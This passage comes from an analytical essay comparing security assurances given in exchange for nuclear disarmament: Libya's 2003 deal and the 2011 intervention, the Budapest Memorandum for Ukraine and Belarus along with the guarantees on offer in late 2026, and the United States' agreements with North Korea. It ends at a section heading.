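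Pauly's coding is also weakened by hindsight. He assigned the codes knowing the outcome, and the only "High" for assurance is in the only row with a concession. He admits to having less direct evidence of how Tripoli interpreted some of the signals. Besides reassuring Qaddafi, the seizure of the *BBC China* showed him that Western spies had penetrated his supplier and that his programme was no longer secret. This made the programme worth less to him, which gave him a reason to trade it away whether or not he trusted the other side.

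Jentleson and Whytock treat the Iraq war as one factor in Libya's disarmament, and probably not the main one. In their account, pressure on a state works when the demand is limited, each concession brings a reward, and refusal has real consequences. It also depends on conditions inside the country, which by the late 1990s had turned against Qaddafi. Libya's oil industry ran on American equipment, and after years of sanctions its engineers were searching junkyards for parts. Qaddafi had survived a coup attempt in 1993 and then an Islamist campaign in which an estimated 600 people died between 1995 and 1998. In 1998 he sided with officials who wanted foreign investment. They argue that he still wanted above all to stay in power, and that good relations with the West had become the better way to do it.

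If that is right, sanctions relief was a form of protection for the regime, because it would bring in money to keep soldiers loyal and the public quiet. Jentleson and Whytock agree with Pauly that none of this would have been enough while Washington still wanted Qaddafi gone, though they think Washington gave up that aim earlier, under the first President Bush and Clinton. They record Libyan requests for reassurance about this at almost every stage from the Lockerbie trial to the last week of the weapons talks. Sanctions explain why Qaddafi was looking for a deal from 1999, and the Iraq war probably made delay look more dangerous, but neither explains how he overcame his fear that the Americans would remove him once he had disarmed.

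### What each side delivered

Libya disarmed quickly. By December 2004, according to Cirincione and Prasad, it had opened ten secret nuclear sites to inspectors and destroyed 3,000 chemical munitions. The Americans and their partners had removed 55,000 pounds of documents and components, Scud-C missiles with their launchers, and more than 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Libya also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests and signed an agreement giving inspectors wider powers. Everything it had bought from Khan's network left the country within nine months of the announcement.

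The rewards came more slowly, and accounts differ on when American sanctions ended. Pauly writes that Bush lifted most of them on 23 April 2005, but Cirincione and Prasad had already reported them lifted four months earlier. Pauly's date is probably a year late, because Jentleson and Whytock cite a White House announcement easing the embargo on 23 April 2004. Bush's *Executive Order 13357* (2004), signed on 20 September, went further. It ended the national emergency that Ronald Reagan had declared in 1986 and revoked the sanctions based on it. Bush gave Libya's disarmament as a reason, as shown in an excerpt published by JURIST's *Executive order lifting US sanctions against Libya [POTUS]* (2004).

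Some sanctions remained after this, although Cirincione and Prasad say that it removed them all. Libya was still on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, and Bush's *Message to the Congress* (2004) noted that restrictions on foreign aid, arms exports and some sensitive goods would therefore continue. Washington restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and took Libya off the list by the end of June, two and a half years after the announcement.

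In November 2004 Qaddafi complained that the world had not properly rewarded Libya for disarming, and said that Iran and North Korea would draw their own conclusions. He wanted more security guarantees from the United States, Europe and Japan, along with civilian technology in exchange for the military technology he had surrendered. Ludovica Castelli, in a 2023 review for the Stimson Center, writes that the weapons systems Libya expected had also failed to arrive. Many of the officials whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in the two years after Qaddafi's remarks felt cheated and humiliated.

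Some of this was unfair. Tom Byrne and Jonathan Corrado, writing for the Pacific Forum, calculate that Libya's exports doubled within two years of the decision and averaged almost five times their earlier level over five years. They credit disarmament with an economic boom, though they acknowledge that high oil prices helped. Prices may have contributed more than they suggest. Libya's annual oil revenue had already doubled before Washington eased its sanctions, from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion in 2000 to 2003.

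In the first nine months, Libya gave up nearly all of the latent capability on which Spaniel's model depends. After that, Qaddafi could do little more than delay a shipment to press for more. In November 2009 he held up enriched uranium that was due to leave the country. Saif explained that Libya was unhappy about trade restrictions, arms sales and a lack of "respect."

### The Joint Letter of 2006

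Britain eventually put a promise in writing on 26 June 2006, when Kim Howells, a junior foreign minister, signed a Joint Letter on Peace and Security in Tripoli with his Libyan counterpart, Abdullati Obidi. Britain sent it to the Security Council, and the full text appears in Jones Parry's *Lettre datée du 28 juin 2006* (2006), the UN's French version. The joint letter deals with several dangers separately.

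| Danger to Qaddafi | What Britain undertook |
|---|---|
| A British attack | Not to threaten or use force against Libya's territory or political independence, or in any other way contrary to the UN's purposes |
| An attack by others with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | To ask the Security Council to act |
| Other foreign threats | To help Libya strengthen its defences |
| Unrest encouraged from Britain | Not to organise, encourage or take part in civil strife, and to respect the principle of non-interference |
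| A revolt by Libyans | Nothing |

Libya and Britain made most of the promises to each other. Both governments also acknowledged a duty to promote human rights and fundamental freedoms, which lawyers for either side could have cited to support their case five years later.

The letter expressed the hope that Libya's decision would serve as an example to other states. The letter was an obviously flawed example because the United States had not signed it. An American official told *Arms Control Today* that it was premature to consider any arrangement involving Washington directly, as Nguyen reported in *UK Offers Libya Security Assurances*. Libya had always cared most about the Americans, who had bombed it in 1986 and whose sanctions hurt most, but they had offered it only friendly words.

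### The decision to intervene

Protests brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt early in 2011 and reached Libya in February. Qaddafi's forces fired on the protesters. On 25 February the UN secretary-general said that more than 1,000 people had died, according to *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016), Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer's defence of the intervention. The Security Council imposed sanctions the next day. By mid-March government troops were closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and the Arab League unexpectedly voted for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the Council passed Resolution 1973, which authorised states to use force to protect civilians.

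An American-led coalition began bombing two days later, and NATO took over the campaign on 31 March. The leading governments soon made clear that they wanted more than the safety of civilians. Before the end of March, Sarkozy and Cameron promised support for a "new beginning" in Libya in their *Joint Statement on Libya*. Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, pressed for a secret programme that supplied arms to rebel militias, according to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2016). In July Britain expelled Qaddafi's remaining diplomats and announced that it no longer recognised his government, as Lawyers for Justice in Libya's *UK Government affirms commitment to the people and the future of Libya* (2011) records. In October rebels found Qaddafi hiding in a sewer pipe. They beat and abused him, as The New York Times' *A New Libya, With ‘Very Little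 Time Left’* (2016) describes, and he died soon afterwards.

The 2003 bargain played almost no part in the American decision to intervene. More than half a dozen participants in the White House discussions told the *New York Times* that nobody had debated what turning on Qaddafi would teach other countries that Washington wanted to disarm. Pauly checked this against the published memoirs. Robert Gates, Joe Biden, Thomas Donilon and William Daley argued against intervening, while Clinton, Susan Rice, Samantha Power, Ben Rhodes and Antony Blinken argued for it. None of them appears to have raised the 2003 deal. The issue came up only when President Obama asked the junior staff, a few of whom worried that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons. The discussion then moved on to the benefits of supporting democracy in the region.

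Nobody seems to have argued that Qaddafi had forfeited his protection by cheating. Burns, who was at the State Department in 2011, later wrote that Qaddafi had kept his side of the deal on terrorism and nuclear weapons. American officials cared more about preventing a massacre than about the deal. In 1970 Washington had looked up its promise about Cuba only after a Soviet diplomat visited, but no great power appealed to the White House on Qaddafi's behalf. He wrote to Congress himself during the bombing to remind it that Libya had voluntarily cancelled its nuclear programme, but the letter did not help him.

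### Was it a breach?

Byrne and Corrado see no real connection between Qaddafi's disarmament and his fall. In their view he disarmed and prospered, and seven years later he provoked an uprising by misrule and lost a civil war. Nobody had offered to protect him from an uprising by his own people. The Security Council authorised force because he was killing protesters, and it would probably have done the same if he had never had a weapons programme or had kept the one he had.

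The Joint Letter gives this view some support. In it, Britain promised not to use force in ways contrary to the UN's purposes, and it could argue that the 2011 intervention kept that promise because the Security Council had authorised it. The United States gave its 2003 assurances in talks about weapons and terrorism, and it would be strange to read them as allowing Qaddafi to shell Benghazi.

That defence works well for the air strikes that stopped the advance on the city, but less well for the seven months that followed. Resolution 1973 authorised the protection of civilians, but the coalition's governments armed the rebels, cut ties with the regime and kept bombing until it fell. Britain had also promised not to encourage civil strife in Libya and to stay out of its internal affairs, which is hard to reconcile with taking the rebels' side in a civil war. Pauly concludes that Britain broke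 its written commitments and that the United States broke an assurance.

That seems right about Britain, at least once the aim became Qaddafi's removal. The American case is less clear, because Washington had signed nothing and had spoken only about its intentions at the time. But its negotiators had repeatedly told the Libyans that the United States did not want regime change, knowing that Qaddafi would not disarm without that assurance. A promise made to obtain something valuable should count for more than a passing remark about current policy.

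The assurances left a gap that any ruler would notice. Qaddafi had asked for protection from invasion and got a version of it, but he was more likely to fall to a revolt that foreign governments then joined. A promise to stay out of a revolt demands much less of a guarantor than a defence pact, because it does not require sending troops to save an ugly regime. It would still have required Obama and Cameron to stay out while Qaddafi's forces attacked Benghazi. Few democratic leaders could be sure of doing that, and an honest negotiator in 2003 could hardly have promised that his successors would.

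The gap matters only if foreign help decided the war, and it probably did. Government forces were winning when the bombing began. Alan Kuperman, a critic of the intervention, argued in a talk summarised in the Strauss Center's *Did the Military Intervention in Libya Succeed?* that without NATO the war would have ended in about six weeks. Without the intervention, the revolt of February 2011 would most likely have failed, though Qaddafi might have fallen later for other reasons.

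### Would a bomb have saved him?

The regime thought disarmament had been a mistake. Cigar cites an interview in which someone very close to Qaddafi said that his only regret was having stopped work on nuclear weapons: "If there were an atom bomb, no one would be attacking us." Qaddafi's son Saif told Russian television that the lesson was to stay strong and never trust NATO.

Byrne and Corrado reply that nuclear weapons are of no use against an uprising. The Soviet Union fell apart with thousands of them, and China had them when protesters filled Tiananmen Square. They are right about the protests in Libya and the rebels who took Benghazi. But French, British and American aircraft turned the war against Qaddafi, and a bomb could have helped him by deterring those governments. They would surely have thought much harder before attacking a nuclear-armed ruler with nothing left to lose, even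 if his missiles could reach only southern Europe.

Qaddafi had no bomb to give up. Saif and Matuq Matuq, the head of the nuclear programme, estimated that in late 2003 Libya was five years from the threshold, while American intelligence at the time thought it might have a warhead by 2007. Braut-Hegghammer considers the Libyan estimate clearly unrealistic. She describes the programme as a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another, largely because the Libyan state was too weak to run them. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, but in 2002 it had only one working cascade of nine machines, and it ran its successful tests without uranium. It depended on Khan for almost everything, and Western intelligence already had informants in his network.

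Pauly is more cautious. He notes that some experts found the programme more advanced than they had expected, and he thinks it impossible to know whether Libya would have succeeded. Qaddafi surely believed in the programme, as Pauly says, and a ruler bargains on what he believes. Still, eight more years before the revolt would have helped only if a supplier had survived, the equipment had worked, and neither the Americans nor the Israelis had bombed the sites after the interception of the *BBC China* exposed them. The chance of all three looks small.

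Given these odds, the bargain was less foolish than it looked in October 2011. A ruler can accept a greater risk of betrayal when the weapon he gives up does less to protect him, and Qaddafi's half-built programme gave him very little protection. It may even have endangered him by giving the Americans a reason to attack. A ruler with working weapons gives up much more by disarming, so he would need a far better promise than Qaddafi got.

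## Ukraine and Belarus, 1994 to 2026: the Budapest Memorandum

Russia, the United States and Britain promised in Budapest on 5 December 1994 to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, in return for Ukraine giving up every nuclear weapon on its territory. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had far more to trade than Qaddafi, and it got a written promise from all three powers. But they made it to a country, and no Ukrainian president could have used it to stay in office.

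### An arsenal Ukraine could not fire

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left strategic nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles, around 40 heavy bombers and roughly 1,900 warheads for them, which made its arsenal the third largest in the world. It also had a few thousand smaller battlefield weapons, which the military had moved to Russia by May 1992.

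Ukrainian officers guarded the missiles, but the launch codes stayed in Moscow. Under a December 1991 agreement, the Russian president needed the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to order a launch. Ukraine could not physically enforce that veto or launch the missiles itself.

Ukraine's parliament declared in 1990, before independence, that the country would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. Mariana Budjeryn's history *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) describes how Ukrainian officials later argued that their country was as much an heir of the Soviet Union as Russia. On that view, Ukraine owned the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory even though it could not fire them, so it could ask for something in exchange for giving them up.

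Some politicians wanted to keep part of the arsenal. In June 1993 Prime Minister Leonid Kuchma, who had once run the factory that built the SS-24 missile, suggested temporarily keeping Ukraine's 46 SS-24s. A month later Russia's parliament declared that Sevastopol, the main naval port in Crimea, was a Russian city.

### What Ukraine asked for

Ukraine wanted payment for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of dismantling the missiles, and a security guarantee. Its talks with Russia seemed to break down in September 1993, and the United States stepped in. Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* recounts the negotiation that followed, which produced the Trilateral Statement of January 1994.

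Under that statement, Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for destruction, and Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to ship at least 200 warheads and receive fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to help pay for this and promised Ukraine at least $175 million in dismantling aid.

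The fuel and the warheads moved in stages, so Ukraine could stop sending warheads if Russia stopped delivering fuel. This part of the bargain was largely self-enforcing, and the last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. The security promise was supposed to last for decades after that, when Ukraine would have nothing left to withhold.

Ukraine demanded a security guarantee that would have amounted to an alliance (Euromaidan Press, 2014), but had to settle for assurances. The titles of the Russian and Ukrainian texts, which have the same legal standing as the English one, nevertheless use the word for "guarantees". American negotiators had already put on record in the January talks that they understood this word in the weaker sense of the English "assurances", but few Ukrainians reading the document in their own language could have known that.

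### The six undertakings

In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), named after the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the three powers made these promises:

1. They would respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
2. They would not threaten or use force against its territory or political independence, and would never use their weapons against it except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows.
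3. They would not use economic coercion to bend Ukraine's sovereign decisions to their own interest and so gain an advantage.
4. They would seek immediate help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if it suffered aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used."
5. They would not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, or any other treaty member without them, unless that state joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies.
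6. They would consult each other and Ukraine if a question arose about these commitments.

The three powers "reaffirm" the first five commitments because they had already accepted similar duties under the UN Charter, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 and their earlier nuclear pledges. They presented only the right to consultations as new. France and China gave similar assurances separately.

The restatement still had some value. While Russia's parliament was disputing Ukraine's claim to Sevastopol, President Boris Yeltsin signed a document that recognised Ukraine's existing borders. This gave Kyiv clear grounds for complaint if a later Russian leader rejected those borders.

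The memorandum was weak because it did not require anyone to defend Ukraine, arm it or punish its attacker after a breach. An invasion with conventional weapons would not clearly trigger the fourth promise, to seek help from the Security Council, and Russia could veto any action there. Ukraine's protection consisted mostly of a promise from Russia, the country it feared, not to attack.

### A promise that outlived presidents

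Leonid Kravchuk, Ukraine's first president, signed the Trilateral Statement in January 1994 and lost an election to Kuchma that July. In Budapest, Kuchma therefore received the assurances that Kravchuk had negotiated.

Kravchuk could accept the arrangement because losing office meant retirement, whereas Qaddafi could expect prison or death. Kravchuk's personal stake was fairly close to his country's. The Ukrainian case is therefore good evidence on whether powerful states keep their promises, but weaker evidence on what it takes to persuade a dictator to disarm.

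The second promise gives a sitting government some incidental protection, because a foreign army that marched on Kyiv to install a new president would violate Ukraine's political independence. The promise does not protect the government against Ukrainian voters or a revolt at home.

### Belarus and the clause on coercion

Belarus received a nearly identical memorandum on the same day. Its president, Alexander Lukashenko, had taken office that July. The last nuclear missiles left Belarus in November 1996, the same month he held a referendum that greatly extended his powers.

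As Lukashenko tightened his rule, the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions over rigged elections and political prisoners. His government complained repeatedly that the American sanctions broke the memorandum's promise not to use economic coercion. In April 2013 the American embassy in Minsk rejected this, saying that the memorandum was not legally binding, though Washington took its political commitments seriously. It added that the sanctions were meant to protect Belarusians' human rights and stop the spread of dangerous weapons, not to gain any advantage for the United States.

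The second half of that reply fits the text fairly well. The three powers had promised not to use coercion to serve their own interests, and it is hard to see what the United States gained when Belarus freed a dissident. Lukashenko saw it differently, because free elections might have ended his rule. He was trying to use a promise made to Belarus to protect his regime.

The first half of the reply did more damage, because the United States had told Belarus that its memorandum was not binding less than a year before Russia broke the matching promise to Ukraine.

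Lukashenko got his protection from Moscow. When huge protests followed the disputed election of August 2020, Vladimir Putin announced that he had formed a reserve of Russian security officers to send to Belarus if the situation got out of control. In 2022 Lukashenko let Russian troops invade Ukraine from Belarusian territory, and his government removed the country's non-nuclear status from its constitution. Russia began moving tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus in 2023. In December 2024 the two presidents signed a security treaty that, according to Putin, also covers Belarus's "constitutional order."

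This is close to a regime-survival guarantee from a patron. In return, Lukashenko gave up much of the independence that the memorandum was supposed to protect. The coercion clause had not helped him, and he finally won substantial relief from American sanctions in 2025 by releasing prisoners.

### Crimea and Russia's reasons

Russia put economic pressure on Ukraine before it used force. In the summer of 2013 it held up Ukrainian goods at the border to discourage Ukraine from signing a trade agreement with the European Union. President Viktor Yanukovych dropped the agreement that November, and protests drove him from Kyiv in February 2014. Russian troops without insignia then took over Crimea, and Russia annexed it in March.

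Russian officials offered several reasons why this did not break the memorandum. On 4 March Putin suggested that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, a new state had emerged, and Russia had signed no binding agreements with it. Russia's UN ambassador produced a letter in which Yanukovych asked for Russian troops. The foreign ministry argued that Russia had never promised to force part of Ukraine's population to stay in the country. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, later said that Russia's only promise had been not to use nuclear weapons.

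Lavrov's claim is wrong, because the promise not to use nuclear weapons is the fifth of six. The claim about a new state would make Russia's promises to Ukraine lapse if a government Russia rejects took power there. Under international law, however, a state keeps its rights and obligations when its government changes, even through a revolution.

Russia relied on that rule when doing so served its interests. It had lent Yanukovych's government $3 billion in December 2013, and it went to court in London to make his successors repay the loan. It also had not treated the mass protests of 2004, which kept Yanukovych out of the presidency, as ending its obligations. In December 2009, while Viktor Yushchenko, who had become president after those protests, was still in office, Russia and the United States jointly reaffirmed the assurances.

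Ukraine asked for the consultations that the memorandum promised. On 5 March 2014 its acting foreign minister met his American and British counterparts, John Kerry and William Hague, in Paris. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. The memorandum sets no deadline for consultations and no penalty for refusing to take part. The United States and its allies imposed sanctions on Russia, and in October Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN, nearly twenty years after it was signed.

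### The invasion of 2022

On 19 February 2022, five days before Russia invaded, President Volodymyr Zelensky told a security conference in Munich that Ukraine had sought consultations three times since 2014 without success. He said he would try once more and warned that, if that failed, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the whole package of 1994.

Putin called the invasion self-defence under the UN Charter, which the second promise allowed. He cited NATO's expansion and the people of the Donbas, the eastern region where Russian-backed forces had fought Kyiv since 2014. He had also suggested that Ukraine might build nuclear weapons. None of this amounted to an armed attack on Russia, and 141 states voted at the UN to deplore Russia's aggression. On the second day of the invasion, Putin urged Ukrainian soldiers to seize power from their leaders.

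Zelensky survived because the Ukrainian army held Kyiv and foreign governments sent weapons. The memorandum did not require those governments to send weapons, though American officials had told the Ukrainians in the 1990s that the United States would respond to a Russian violation. The promise may have strengthened the case for helping, but European governments had a good reason to help anyway because they feared Russia.

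Some Americans now accuse their own government of breaching the memorandum. The South Seattle Emerald's *Weekend Reads the Budapest Memorandum* (2025) argued that President Trump had violated two sections within five weeks of taking office, partly by siding with Russia. His demands that winter for a large share of Ukraine's mineral wealth are harder to defend than the sanctions on Belarus, because Washington could no longer argue that it wanted no advantage for itself.

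### Could Ukraine have kept the weapons?

Many people, including officials in Pyongyang and Tehran, have concluded from the war that Ukraine should never have disarmed. Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum as president, said in 2023 that he regretted persuading Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons and that Russia would not have invaded if Ukraine had kept them. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) that Ukraine could not hold off Russia with conventional forces and that no outside power would give it a meaningful guarantee.

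He was right about the guarantee. Ukraine also had more to build on than most countries that have sought nuclear weapons, including a missile factory, skilled engineers and 1,900 warheads. Some of those warheads would have been enough to make Putin hesitate.

But Ukraine would first have had to take control of the weapons, which meant replacing or bypassing the Russian command system. Warheads also age, and Ukraine had no plant to service or replace them. Prices in Ukraine rose about a hundredfold in 1993, so the government could hardly have paid for a new nuclear industry. The United States and Europe had made good relations depend on disarmament. Budjeryn has also stressed that keeping the arsenal would have cost Ukraine a great deal of money and badly damaged its standing abroad.

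The attempt would have been dangerous, because Russia would have watched its neighbour work towards control of weapons that it could not yet fire. In Powell's model, this kind of shift in power leads to war. Moscow could have presented a raid on the missile bases as the recovery of its own property, and Washington might not have objected strongly.

A working Ukrainian deterrent would probably have prevented the invasion of 2022, but Kyiv did not have that option in 1994. It could accept fuel, money and a weak promise, or spend years isolated and exposed for an uncertain chance at a usable weapon. Accepting was probably the better choice, for much the same reason as in Qaddafi's case. No government was offering Ukraine a stronger promise.

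### The guarantees on offer in late 2026

The first attempt to replace the memorandum came weeks after the invasion, in talks that ended in Istanbul in the spring of 2022. Negotiators drafted a treaty under which several powers would defend a neutral Ukraine. Russia wanted to be one of the guarantors and proposed that they act only if all of them agreed, which would have let Russia, the most likely attacker, block the response to its own attack.

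The current European offer leaves Russia out. The German government published it in a *Joint Statement* (Bundesregierung, 2026) on 19 November, after a Berlin meeting of the Coalition of the Willing, a group of states that support Ukraine. The leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine agreed that Ukraine must have "robust and legally binding" guarantees once a ceasefire begins. These could include long-term military aid, a European-led force with American support, a US-led ceasefire monitoring system, and a binding commitment to "take measures" if Russia attacks again.

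At the same meeting Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, raised the possibility of an American guarantee based on Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia accepts Article 5-style security guarantees for Ukraine, Kushner claims*, Kushner said Trump was open to the idea if it served America's interest and was part of a broader package.

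| | Memorandum of 1994 | Offers of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Russia, Britain and the United States | European allies and, separately, the United States |
| Response to an attack | Consultations, and an appeal to the Security Council if nuclear weapons are involved | Measures to restore peace and security; an American commitment based on Article 5 |
| Foreign forces in Ukraine | None | A European-led force, but no American troops |
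| Penalty for a Russian breach | None | A return of EU sanctions |
| Legal form | Not binding, in Washington's view | Binding, subject to each country's procedures |
| Status | In force from signature | Unsigned, and tied to a ceasefire |

The most important change is in who would have to act. In 1994 Ukraine relied mainly on Russia's promise not to attack it. It would now rely on its friends' promise to come to its aid, which Pauly calls a positive assurance. Such a promise does not depend on Putin's good faith, but it is much harder for the guarantor to keep, and the wording is vague as a result. The leaders in Berlin listed what the guarantees "could include", and a commitment to "take measures" might mean troops or another round of sanctions.

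Article 5 also requires less than is commonly believed, since each NATO member decides for itself what action is necessary. Allies believe in it largely because American forces are already in Europe and would be involved from the start. Zelensky asked whether American troops would be stationed in Ukraine, and the US government told him they would not be. American officials compared the proposed guarantee to their arrangements with Israel, but no treaty obliges the United States to fight for Israel.

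Zelensky has therefore pressed the United States and Europe to say how they would respond to a new Russian attack, Euronews reports in *Zelenskyy asks US to clarify Article 5-like guarantee* (2026). Zoria (2026), in *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*, reports that Kushner would send any guarantee to Congress and wants it to be unlikely ever to be used. A vote in Congress would make it harder for a later president to dismiss the promise as merely political, as the embassy in Minsk did in 2013. The second condition is more worrying, because a guarantee can go unused either when it deters attacks or when the guarantor defines an attack very narrowly.

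On 21 November Zelensky said he had still seen nothing concrete in writing. By the end of the month he was discussing "concrete options" in Kyiv with General Alexus Grynkewich, the commander of American forces in Europe, according to New Vision's *Zelensky discusses 'concrete' security guarantees with top NATO commander* (2026).

Russia's position is unclear. Kushner claimed that the Russians were comfortable with a guarantee based on Article 5. The Moscow Times' *Russia Pushes Back Against U.S. Idea of NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026) reports that the next day Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, called any "quasi-membership" of NATO for Ukraine unacceptable. Meduza's *Russia opposes granting Ukraine security guarantees modeled on NATO’s Article 5* (2026) gives two more accounts, which conflict with each other. The *Washington Post* reported that Putin had privately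 accepted such guarantees if Ukraine stayed out of the alliance, while a source told the news agency RBC-Ukraine that Russia opposed them. That source described the guarantees under discussion as essentially American support for a European force.

Ukraine may also have to give up territory in return for the promise. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump team's NATO-style Ukraine security proposal raises cautious hopes in Europe* reports that American officials have asked whether Ukraine would give up all of the Donbas in exchange for full NATO membership. In the same article, Grégoire Roos of Chatham House warned that a guarantee could become a "Trojan horse" if NATO also agreed to limit its forces in Eastern Europe. The trade has the same flaw as the one in 1994. Ukraine would hand over fortified land that it could not easily recover, and would then depend on allies who could change their minds.

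European governments are also trying to create a way to penalize Russia if it breaches a peace agreement. Nowakowsky (2026), in *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*, describes a plan to lift sanctions gradually as Russia complies and restore them immediately if it does not. Immediate restoration matters because new EU sanctions normally need the consent of every member government. Ukraine, its allies and NATO urged Russia on 4 December to agree on a date for talks, in the Prime Minister's Office's *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation* (2026). As of 7 December, Russia had not accepted the proposed format.

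None of these offers protects Zelensky's own position. An American peace plan of November 2025 paired security guarantees for Ukraine with a requirement to hold elections within 100 days. If he signed such a deal and lost the vote, the guarantee would pass to his successor, as the assurances Kravchuk had negotiated passed to Kuchma.

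## North Korea, 1994 to 2026: security guarantees offered and refused

Between 1993 and 2018 the United States told North Korea in writing several times that it would not attack or did not intend to. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea’s Little Rocket Man* (Croucher, 2026) cites an estimate by the Stockholm institute SIPRI that the country now has about 60 warheads. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, so its rulers have always treated the state's security as their own. Unlike Qaddafi, who also negotiated for himself, the Kims acquired working nuclear weapons.

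### What Washington promised

The Korean War stopped in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty, and American troops have stayed in the South ever since. For decades a treaty bound the Soviet Union to defend the North, but Russia let it lapse after the Soviet collapse, and in 1992 China opened diplomatic relations with South Korea. Kim Il Sung, the North's founder, was losing his patrons just as inspectors caught him understating how much plutonium he had made. In March 1993 he announced that he would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That June American diplomats persuaded him to suspend the decision and agreed with his envoys on principles that included non-interference in each other's internal affairs and assurances against the use of force.

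Four later documents set out what each side would do. They call North Korea by its official initials, DPRK.

| Document | What the United States promised | What North Korea promised |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework, October 1994 | "Formal assurances" against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons; two power reactors; 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year; moves towards full diplomatic relations | To freeze its plutonium programme under inspection, and dismantle it by the time the new reactors were finished |
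| Joint communiqué, October 2000 | That neither government "would have hostile intent toward the other" | To launch no long-range missiles while talks about them continued |
| Joint statement, September 2005 | That it had "no intention to attack or invade the DPRK with nuclear or conventional weapons" | To abandon all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes |
| Singapore statement, June 2018 | To "provide security guarantees to the DPRK" | To work towards "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula" |

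The 1994 assurance covered only nuclear attack, although a conventional invasion was more likely to remove the Kims from power. The texts of 2000 and 2005 described American intentions, which the next president could change. The statement President Trump signed in Singapore used the word "guarantees", which American negotiators had refused to use with Ukraine, but it did not specify what he was guaranteeing or how.

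None of the four contains a promise about the ruler's hold on power or mentions a revolt. The closest thing to a guarantee of the regime's survival came in August 2017, when Secretary of State Rex Tillerson told reporters that the United States did not seek regime change, the regime's collapse, a faster reunification of Korea or an excuse to send troops north. That list fairly closely matches what a North Korean ruler would fear. Seven weeks later, Trump told the UN that he might have to "totally destroy" North Korea.

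### How the Agreed Framework ended

North Korea froze its reactors at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, within weeks of signing. Inspectors lived there for eight years, and in that time the North separated no plutonium. Without the freeze, it could have made enough for dozens of bombs.

The American side of the deal went badly from the start. Republicans who disliked it won control of Congress the following month, and the money for fuel oil often came late. The international consortium in charge of the new reactors was supposed to finish them by about 2003 but didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002. The two governments never opened the liaison offices that were meant to lead to embassies.

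North Korea cheated as well. In the late 1990s it bought enrichment technology, including centrifuges, from A. Q. Khan, who was also supplying Libya. This breached the framework, which had committed North Korea to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment. North Korea may have been hedging against American bad faith, or it may never have meant to disarm, and the purchase is consistent with both explanations.

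The communiqué of October 2000 came out of a late attempt to add missiles to the bargain. Kim Jong Il, Kim Il Sung's son and successor, sent a senior marshal to the White House, and Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, went to Pyongyang, but President Clinton left office before the two sides could complete a deal. In January 2002, fifteen months after both governments had said they had no hostile intent toward each other, President George W. Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". A nuclear policy review that leaked in March listed it among the countries against which the United States might need nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the assurance of 1994.

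In October 2002 an American envoy confronted the North Koreans about uranium enrichment. He reported that they had admitted to it, but they later denied making the admission. The consortium stopped supplying oil, Kim Jong Il expelled the inspectors and restarted his reactor, and in January 2003 he left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Bush administration had good grounds for complaint, but it gave up a working freeze on plutonium over a uranium programme that was years from producing anything.

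### The joint statement of 2005

North Korea now asked for a non-aggression treaty. Bush ruled that out in October 2003 and offered instead a written assurance, which the North's neighbours would also sign. Talks among the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia led to a joint statement in September 2005. Its security assurance covered conventional attack, for the first time since 1993, and the six governments agreed to proceed "action for action".

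The joint statement of September 2005 ran into trouble within a day. North Korea announced that it would not disarm until it received a power reactor, whereas the Americans had said they would discuss a reactor only after it disarmed. Four days before the agreement, the US Treasury had accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering North Korean money, and the authorities there froze about $25 million. The sum was small for a state, but other banks became afraid and stopped dealing with North Koreans, which threatened the foreign income of the ruler's own circle. One part of the American government was punishing the regime while another was promising to live with it in peace. Pauly's advice to tie each demand to its own punishment is hard to follow when different departments make the demands.

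North Korea boycotted the talks and tested a bomb in October 2006. Washington then returned the money, and the deal revived for a while. Pyongyang shut down Yongbyon and, in June 2008, blew up its cooling tower. Bush took North Korea off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. The talks broke down that December because the North would not put in writing what inspectors could sample. According to American intelligence, it had also helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. North Korea tested a second weapon in May 2009.

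### Libya as a warning

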